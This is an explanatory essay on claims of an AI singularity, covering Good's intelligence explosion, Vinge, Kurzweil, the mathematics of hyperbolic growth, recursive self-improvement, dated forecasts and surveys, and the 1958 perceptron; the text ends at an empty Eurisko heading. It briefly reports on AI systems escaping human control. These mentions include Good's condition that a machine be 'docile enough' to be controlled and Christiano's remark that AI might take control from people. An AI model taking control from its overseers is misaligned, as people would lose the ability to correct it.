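# Claims of an AI Singularity, Their Science-Fiction Language and the Evidence

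## What do people mean by an AI singularity?

Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast in December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity," according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). In this sense, a singularity is a supposed point at which AI drives change too fast for people to follow or predict. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. Since the 1950s, writers have used the word for several ideas: technological progress that keeps speeding up, a future nobody can foresee, machines that design better machines, and a merger of people with their technology.

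There is no agreed threshold for a singularity, so no measurement can settle whether one has begun. In an August 2026 letter to investors, the founders of the payments company Stripe said the world had entered the singularity on January 1, but they also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*).

### The main senses of the word

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He gave no date for the conversation and no argument for the idea, and the sentence does not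 mention intelligent machines. It is unclear how much of the wording is von Neumann's, because Ulam was describing the conversation. Later writers turned his description into a quotation.

I. J. Good, a statistician, supplied a mechanism seven years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he did not try to guess. An ultraintelligent machine, by his definition, far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. With the steps that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made explicit, Good's argument runs as follows:

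1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. The machine is itself something people designed, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. Each new machine is enough of an improvement to design a successor that is better again by a similar margin.
5. Therefore, unless something interrupts the process, machines will come to exceed human intelligence by a very wide margin.

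Good called this process an "intelligence explosion." The argument depends mostly on step 4, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names three ways this could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. Whether a series of machines, each improving the next, leads to an explosion therefore depends on the size of the gains.

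Chalmers shows that the argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps to build systems with more of the same ability, and a link from that ability to whatever people care about. He found such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, but considered neither obvious.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity," first in a 1983 magazine article and then in a paper for a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) identified the cause as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. This could happen if computers or large networks "wake up," if people join with computers so closely that the pair counts as superhuman, or if biologists improve the human brain. He called the event a singularity because people's existing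 models of the world could not predict what comes after it, when "a new reality rules." He thought that von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind, and that Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not stay a tool. Vinge did quote Good's condition, which Chalmers's quotation omits, that the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

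Vinge also wrote that if no singularity came, improvement in hardware would level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. This prediction bears on today's announcements about chips.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. People would merge with their machines, leaving no distinction between the two. Kurzweil's main evidence is a long record of acceleration. He estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He added that growth would involve no mathematical break, since its rate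 would stay finite, and that the change would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), by contrast, defines the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in history, beyond which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents.

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

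| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after its creation is wholly unpredictable | Vinge |
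| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future remains predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. They also assume that progress follows the same curve even when much faster minds are doing the work, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

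None of the core claims implies the others either. Technology could accelerate for a century while human engineers did all the designing. A machine smarter than anyone might be impossible to predict and still be unable to build a better machine. An intelligence explosion could begin after decades of slow progress. Evidence for a singularity in one sense is therefore weak or no evidence for a singularity in another. Stripe's founders, for example, saw signs of a singularity in a surge of new companies on their platform. That surge may well be evidence of accelerating change, but it is not direct evidence about whether machines are designing better machines.

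### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Only one sense of the word matches its mathematical meaning. Chalmers calls it the strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. A short equation shows what that would take. Let x be the level of technology and t be time, and suppose that

dx/dt = x^k

The left side is the speed at which x grows. The exponent k sets how strongly the present level of technology feeds back into that speed. If k = 1, doubling x doubles the speed of growth. If k = 2, doubling x makes growth four times as fast. Starting from x = 1 at t = 0, the solution is x = e^t in the first case and x = 1/(1 − t) in the second:

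| Time t | x when k = 1 | x when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |

With k = 1, growth is exponential, and x becomes enormous (about 485 million at t = 20) but stays finite at every date. With k = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula divides by zero at t = 1. The exponential curve always takes 0.69 units of time to double. The hyperbolic curve takes half a unit to double, then a quarter, then an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit.

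Any k above 1 gives a finite date, though it may be distant. From the same starting point, the date is t = 1/(k − 1), so k = 1.1 gives t = 10. When k is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. With k = 0.5, for example, x reaches only 121 at t = 20.

The "speed explosion," as Chalmers calls it, is also a hyperbolic process. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published the argument in 1985. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, although he thinks machines could still go far beyond human speed before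 they met a physical limit. A formula that reaches infinity on some date is best read as a sign that it will stop holding before then.

Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with the function y = 1/x, the hyperbolic curve above with x as the time remaining. But he forecasts exponential growth at a rate that itself increases exponentially, which also stays finite at every date. He places the start of the visible change at the "knee" of the curve, although a plain exponential curve has no such point. Where the knee appears depends on the graph's scale, so the mathematics of exponential growth cannot be used to identify a year in which a singularity begins.

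### Recursive self-improvement, and four claims that run together

Companies now talk less about intelligence explosions than about recursive self-improvement, often shortened to RSI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not there yet." OpenAI uses it more broadly, for AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's statement that today's systems show "early signs" of RSI, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, is fairly easy to satisfy under this broad definition, but would be a much larger claim under Anthropic's.

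Researchers are no more consistent in their use of terms. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found "self-improvement" applied to everything from a model that corrects its own draft to a system that conducts AI research. They distinguish these systems mainly by how improvement is measured. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves as measured by a fixed, external test. In open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI), it also changes the test or the process by which it improves, and no external standard constrains it. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded, and people still audit the results, though they caution that outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish.

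*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between AI that assists research, improvements in AI that reinforce this assistance, and research autonomous enough to sustain recursive improvement. Announcements often start from a more modest advance, a better component. Different kinds of evidence are needed for each of four claims: that AI improved one component, that AI speeds up a team, that AI can do the whole research job, and that progress is reinforcing itself without limit.

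The evidence that a component has improved is a comparison with the best earlier version on the same test, preferably one that outsiders can repeat. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model's proposals with automated scoring, has improved algorithms by this standard, including some in infrastructure relevant to AI development. Such results can be solid and still leave the larger claims open. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that these systems make their products more efficient but leave the efficiency of the research process unchanged.

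To say that AI speeds up a team is to make a claim about uplift, which is how much more, or faster, people work with AI than without it. Testing this claim requires comparing similar work done with and without AI, ideally assigned at random, and counting finished results. Counts of activity can mislead. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review of that code has become a bottleneck.

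To show that AI can do the whole research job, a company would need a system that picks the question, does the work and judges the outcome, with results that hold up when others check them. OpenAI treats this as a separate, later goal than assistance. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that sets its own questions. Anthropic described a case in between, in which its AI agents designed every experiment in a project on an open safety problem, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

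Fully automating AI research would not guarantee self-feeding progress, because automated researchers might find each advance harder than the last and slow down. Full automation is not strictly necessary either, since a loop that still includes people can also gain speed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak loops of this kind are arguably already at work, but that they may fizzle out, partly because methods of evaluating the results may not keep up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for self-feeding progress as a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. It compares the extra research productivity generated by an improvement in AI with the added difficulty of the next improvement. Growth amplifies itself once the gain outweighs the added difficulty, and this threshold is not tied to any particular level of intelligence.

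Evidence for that would need to cover several generations of AI and show gains that remain after subtracting the effect of extra money, chips and staff. Even good data might not settle the matter early. In the equation above, the curves for k = 1 and k = 1.1 are at 2.72 and 2.87 when t = 1, a gap that measurement error could hide, although only the second ever reaches infinity. The sign to look for is shrinking doubling times. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. However, a single change of pace fits a one-time switch to a faster exponential just as well as it fits hyperbolic growth, and task length doesn't measure how fast research advances.

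## Who has predicted a singularity, and what became of the dates?

People have put dates on a singularity, or on the machines that might bring one about, since the 1960s. Nearly all the dates that have come due passed without the predicted event. Several of the best-known dates are still ahead, including 2030, the end of Vernor Vinge's range, and Ray Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045. In November 2026 some forecasters moved their dates earlier, to 2027. Some of these predictions are about a machine as capable as a person, others are about a machine far beyond any person, and only a few are about runaway growth.

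### Dated predictions from 1965 to 2005

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought its designers would first need to understand more about the brain or about thought. He believed that a modified version of Donald Hebb's cell assembly theory, in which groups of connected neurons embody memories and meanings, already explained part of it. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good had described an intelligence explosion by 1959, and in 1970 he expected the machine in about 1993 or 1994, but no one had built one by the end of the century.

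Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He regarded thinking as information processing, and programs of the time already imitated parts of it. He expected people to keep working, because employers would still hire them wherever they were cheap relative to machines, and he did not predict a runaway. By his 1985 deadline, computers could do only a small part of human work.

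The most extreme early date may come from a misquotation. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon after have incalculable powers. That would have put an intelligence explosion between 1973 and 1978. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also wrote that other researchers thought this timetable optimistic and commonly estimated 15 years, or 1985. If he reported their views accurately, high expectations were common in the field even if Minsky was misquoted.

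In his 1985 paper, the source of the speed-explosion argument, Ray Solomonoff estimated when AI would reach a series of milestones, ending with machines well beyond a single human. He gave no calendar date for the runaway to what he called the "infinity point", because he timed it from when AI can take over the work of the computer science community. Such a prediction can't be refuted by the passing of a particular year, but it also gave readers in 1985 little to check.

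The roboticist Hans Moravec based his dates on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he compared the work done by the retina with that of computer vision programs, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10 trillion calculations per second. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both came early. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed in 2003 for some $5 million, and by 2017 a $699 graphics card was slightly faster. Neither had anything like human intelligence, so hardware was not the only thing missing. Moravec also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038.

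Vinge relied largely on the same trend. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He then remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, so he named specific years to keep his prediction from receding too. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years have passed, but the range extends to 2030. Whether the means existed in 2023 is debatable, since Vinge did not say how anyone would recognize them before they had been used.

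Eliezer Yudkowsky got his first date, 2021, from a similar calculation in a 1996 essay he wrote as a teenager. He combined the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. By 2001 he expected that the AI his own institute planned to build would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both predicted dates have passed. Yudkowsky has since disowned his writings from that period and argued against confident predictions of timing.

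Kurzweil predicts two separate events. By 2029, he expects a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He has a $20,000 bet on this, made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under written rules that include hours of interviews. The singularity follows in 2045, for which *The Singularity Is Near* gives this arithmetic:

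1. One human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10^26.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy a computer that performs 10^26 calculations per second.
3. If the world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing, it will buy a billion times that amount.
4. The machine intelligence created in that year will therefore be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today.

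In the last step, Kurzweil treats calculations per second as a measure of intelligence, an assumption that failed for Moravec. He also argues that scientists will learn how the brain works in time to write the software. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and neither has arrived.

Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky all extended much the same trend in computer hardware to the point where it would roughly match the power of a human brain. Their agreement on the first half of this century is therefore weaker evidence than four independent arguments would be.

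### The formula that reached infinity in November 2026

One forecast of a mathematical singularity, whose date arrived very recently, concerned human population rather than computers. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026." They calculated that the population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

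Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth. The three reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. They let the growth rate per person rise with the population N:

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a and k are constants to be estimated from data. The solution is a hyperbola, N = K/(T − t)^k, where T is the year in which the population becomes infinite and K is another constant. Fitting this curve to 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

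N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical deviation from the data was about 7%. The date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, so choosing a Friday the 13th was partly a joke.

For 1960, the time remaining is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this is 64.1, and the formula gives 2.79 billion people. For 2020, the time remaining is 6.87 years, which becomes 6.74, and the formula gives 26.6 billion. The table compares the formula's results for these and other years with demographers' current population estimates.

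| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby reported this in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule," and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same for 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. The formula's figure then overtook the actual population. For the day before doomsday, the formula gives roughly 62 trillion people, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

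In the formula, the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which comes to 1.5% a year in 1960 and 14% in 2020. Even if nobody died, 14% growth would require more than half of all women of childbearing age to have a baby every year. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failed prediction to the model's lack of any limit on resources. Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking outlet, attributes it to falling birth rates. Birth rates are the better explanation, because food per person rose while growth slowed, and people were having fewer children as they became richer.

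An essay from the SSC Podcast (2019), based on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a feedback loop between population and technology. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which meant more food, which meant more people. The loop broke when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. The essay suggests that if AI can do research, wealth could buy researchers directly, and the loop might start again. The argument is speculative, as the essay acknowledges, but it raises the right question of whether each link in the loop holds, which a good fit to past data doesn't answer.

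Von Foerster and his co-authors defended their extrapolation by arguing that it went only 4% beyond their last observation. That was true in years, but a hyperbolic curve doubles infinitely many times in that last 4%, so almost all the predicted growth lay outside the data.

### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

A popular explanation for failed AI dates is wishful thinking. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect the technology just in time for themselves. The writer Kevin Kelly later gave the name Maes–Garreau law to the idea that people predict a longed-for technology will arrive shortly before they are likely to die. Good and Vinge seem to fit. Good turned 84 in the last month of the twentieth century, and Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been 85 at the start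 of 2030. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil fit less well, since Yudkowsky was 41 in 2021 and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI just before their own expected deaths. They used a database of 257 AI predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For forecasters whose age they knew, they compared the predicted date with the forecaster's expected death, assuming a life expectancy of 80 years, and found no such pattern. They did find support for another piece of folklore, that AI is always about twenty years away, since over a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and current predictions looked much like those that had already failed.

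The last comparison is less damning than it sounds, because predictions that had failed by 2012 were bound to have short horizons, however much the forecasters knew. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by then only if its date was less than 42 years ahead.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts, later re-examined the same database. If people predict that AI will arrive within their own lifetimes, older forecasters should predict shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and length of wait, and concluded that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. It found more support for a bias in who makes public predictions. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date, so public statements give earlier dates than survey answers. AI Impacts estimated that the two medians differ by less than a decade.

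### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Surveys reduce this problem by asking many people the same question, including people who would not write a manifesto. The table gives the year by which each group thought the event had a 50% chance of happening.

| When asked | Group | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Four groups of experts | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
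| 2016 | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2058 or 2061 |
| 2019 | AI researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus, a forecasting site | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by the site's four conditions | 2033 |

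The 2016 survey has two dates because *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2058, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2061. Small differences like this are expected, because respondents supply only a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment.

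The wording of the question strongly affects the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance of all occupations being fully automated only by 2116. Machines that met the first condition could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Quoting either year as the experts' date for human-level AI is therefore misleading unless the question is quoted too.

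The predicted date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. This does not match the joke that AI is always twenty years away, which would require the date to move one year later every year. However, *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their even-odds date later, from 2062 to 2076.

Recent expert forecasts are still far from unanimous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers a panel gave in April and May 2026, using a strict definition of AGI: a commercial system that beats the 90th percentile of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks, in every occupation that involves them, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.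 Assuming that happens, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

The experts' 2050 date is conditional on AGI coming this century. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional date lies between those years, probably in the late 2050s. That is over two decades later than the Metaculus date from the same spring or winter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the Metaculus median fell from 50 years away, and that the forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

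Panels of this kind have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters had expected AI at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, but it reached that level in the spring. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

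Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is judging a debate he took part in, but he includes his own wrong predictions. He also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People underestimated AI's abilities more than its effect on the economy, and most definitions of a singularity depend on both.

### The forecasts of November 2026

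The most closely watched dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged it in 2025 to be a garbled but basically reasonable account of what had happened since. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding, then automates AI research, and reaches superintelligence, all within 2027.

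The group's mode, the year it considered most likely, was 2027, but its members' medians were later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still expect the event to come after it. Much of the coverage missed this distinction. When Kokotajlo gave a later date, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated it as the collapse of a prediction and repeated his view that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science." AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says similar news reports contained substantial errors.

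Still, the dates did move back, and then forward again:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to 75%.
- In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it.
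- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their dates slightly, using a new method based on uplift. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. The method estimates how quickly that gain doubles and extends the trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder.
- In November, all the authors of the next update said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027.

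The November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the boldest. It describes a stage at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of reaching this stage before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

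The change was mainly due to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. They then used this and other figures to estimate dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste," or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated give late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

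The dates agree well but are not independent, because most of them use a few months of data from one company, some of it self-reported. There is also reason for caution about the model, because in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. A surprise that large suggests that the world has changed, the new estimate is too high, or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model erred, but had not settled on an explanation when they published. Small changes in the inputs also shift the predicted arrival, which moved later when they required the runs to match a lower acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 as well.

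Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Christiano said AI systems might take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. He also thought much of the revision was overdue, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. If he is right, people learned less in November than the sudden shift in dates suggests.

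### How much missed dates can show

The failed predictions are mainly evidence against the reasoning that produced them. The computing power Moravec predicted arrived early, but the intelligence he expected with it did not, so a date based only on when computers match the brain's speed now deserves little weight. Von Foerster's curve shows that any forecast based on a feedback loop can fail, because one link in the loop can weaken while the curve still fits the data. Neither failure directly refutes a forecast based on how much AI is speeding up research, but such a forecast also assumes that a feedback loop will continue.

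Counting misses is less informative than it seems. An event that happens only once will have nothing but failed predictions before it, whether it comes next year, in a century or never. A simple calculation shows how far the bare record can take anyone. Suppose that the chance of the event is the same every year, that nothing is known about that chance at the outset, and that the event has failed to occur for n years. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the chance that it occurs within the next m years as

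m / (n + m + 1)

Based on the 61 years since Good's paper, the chance for the next 20 years is 20/82, or 24%, and the chance for the next year is 1/63, or 1.6%. These figures depend on the starting year and ignore everything known about AI, so they are not a serious forecast. But they show that the chance for the next 20 years can still be substantial after sixty years of misses, and that a claim of better than even odds for a single year needs strong evidence of another kind.

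Early forecasters expected too much progress, while those of the past two years mostly expected too little. A reader who dismissed every near date because Simon was wrong in 1965 would have made poor forecasts in 2024 of AI's progress in mathematics.

Some of the open dates will be easier to judge than others. Kurzweil's bet has judges and written rules, but his 2045 singularity has no agreed test. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast names a specific year, but its milestone depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff, which outsiders may not be able to observe. A deliberate slowdown would also leave the forecast untested, because it assumes there won't be one.

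## How did earlier announcements of thinking machines compare with what the machines did?

Claims about a particular machine are easier to check than predictions of when a singularity will happen, because someone usually recorded what the machine did. Five well-documented cases are the perceptron of 1958, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, Japan's Fifth Generation project, IBM's Watson and Facebook's negotiating chatbots. The demonstrations that took place were usually genuine, and most of the errors came from what people inferred from them.

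### The perceptron

On July 7, 1958, the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington about the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence," as Brennek recounts in *The machine that learned too early* (2026). The newspaper also reported predictions that later perceptrons would recognize people, call out their names and translate speech instantly.

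No perceptron had been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer that belonged to the Weather Bureau. The program read cards with squares marked on the left or the right. After about fifty trials it began to print one letter for left and another for right, and in one experiment it was correct 97 times out of 100. A perceptron groups images by how much they overlap on its grid of sensors, so the program did not need to recognize a square, and any mark of similar size in the same place would have worked.

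The machine that Rosenblatt's team went on to build, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors connected to 512 association units, which were connected in turn to eight response units. A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. After each wrong answer, the trainer adjusts the weights by this rule:

change in weight = η × (t − o) × v

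Here t is the correct response (1 for on, 0 for off), o is the actual response, v is the incoming signal and η is a small step size. If the unit stayed off when it should have switched on, every active connection gets slightly stronger. Rosenblatt proved that if suitable weights exist, this procedure finds them in a finite number of steps.

For some tasks, no choice of weights works. Suppose a unit switches on when the weighted sum of its two inputs reaches a threshold, and it should do so only when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive or. The threshold must be above zero, or the unit would be on with no input. Each weight must reach the threshold by itself. But then the two weights together exceed it, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

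In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the press for much of the hostility his work had met. He likened the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, about a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy. He described the perceptron more as a model of the brain than as an invention, and admitted that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigor.

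The complaint is only partly fair, because Rosenblatt (1958) himself opened an article in his laboratory's summer 1958 magazine with the human-like machines of science fiction and announced that the world was about to see one born. He wrote that it would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control." That claim applied to a new version, and he supported it with a theorem while the simulations were still under way. The version he had already tested needed training, and without it ended up giving the same response to everything it was shown.

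The same article was more cautious about uses. Rosenblatt thought that a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, but that translating speech was a stage beyond what seemed attainable, and he wrote that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future." Such qualifications were easily lost. The Times had reported his view that "in principle" people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious, but Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes the sentence without "in principle."

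In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not compute. Funding had already been moving to symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and facts, and many researchers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran, who studied the controversy, argues that this reading owed much to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. In the 1980s researchers learned to train networks with an added "hidden" layer, which can compute exclusive or. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) describes that layer as the key to overcoming the perceptron's limits. Today's neural networks recognize faces, read handwriting and translate speech, so several of the 1958 forecasts came true, but decades later and with much larger networks.

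### Eurisko

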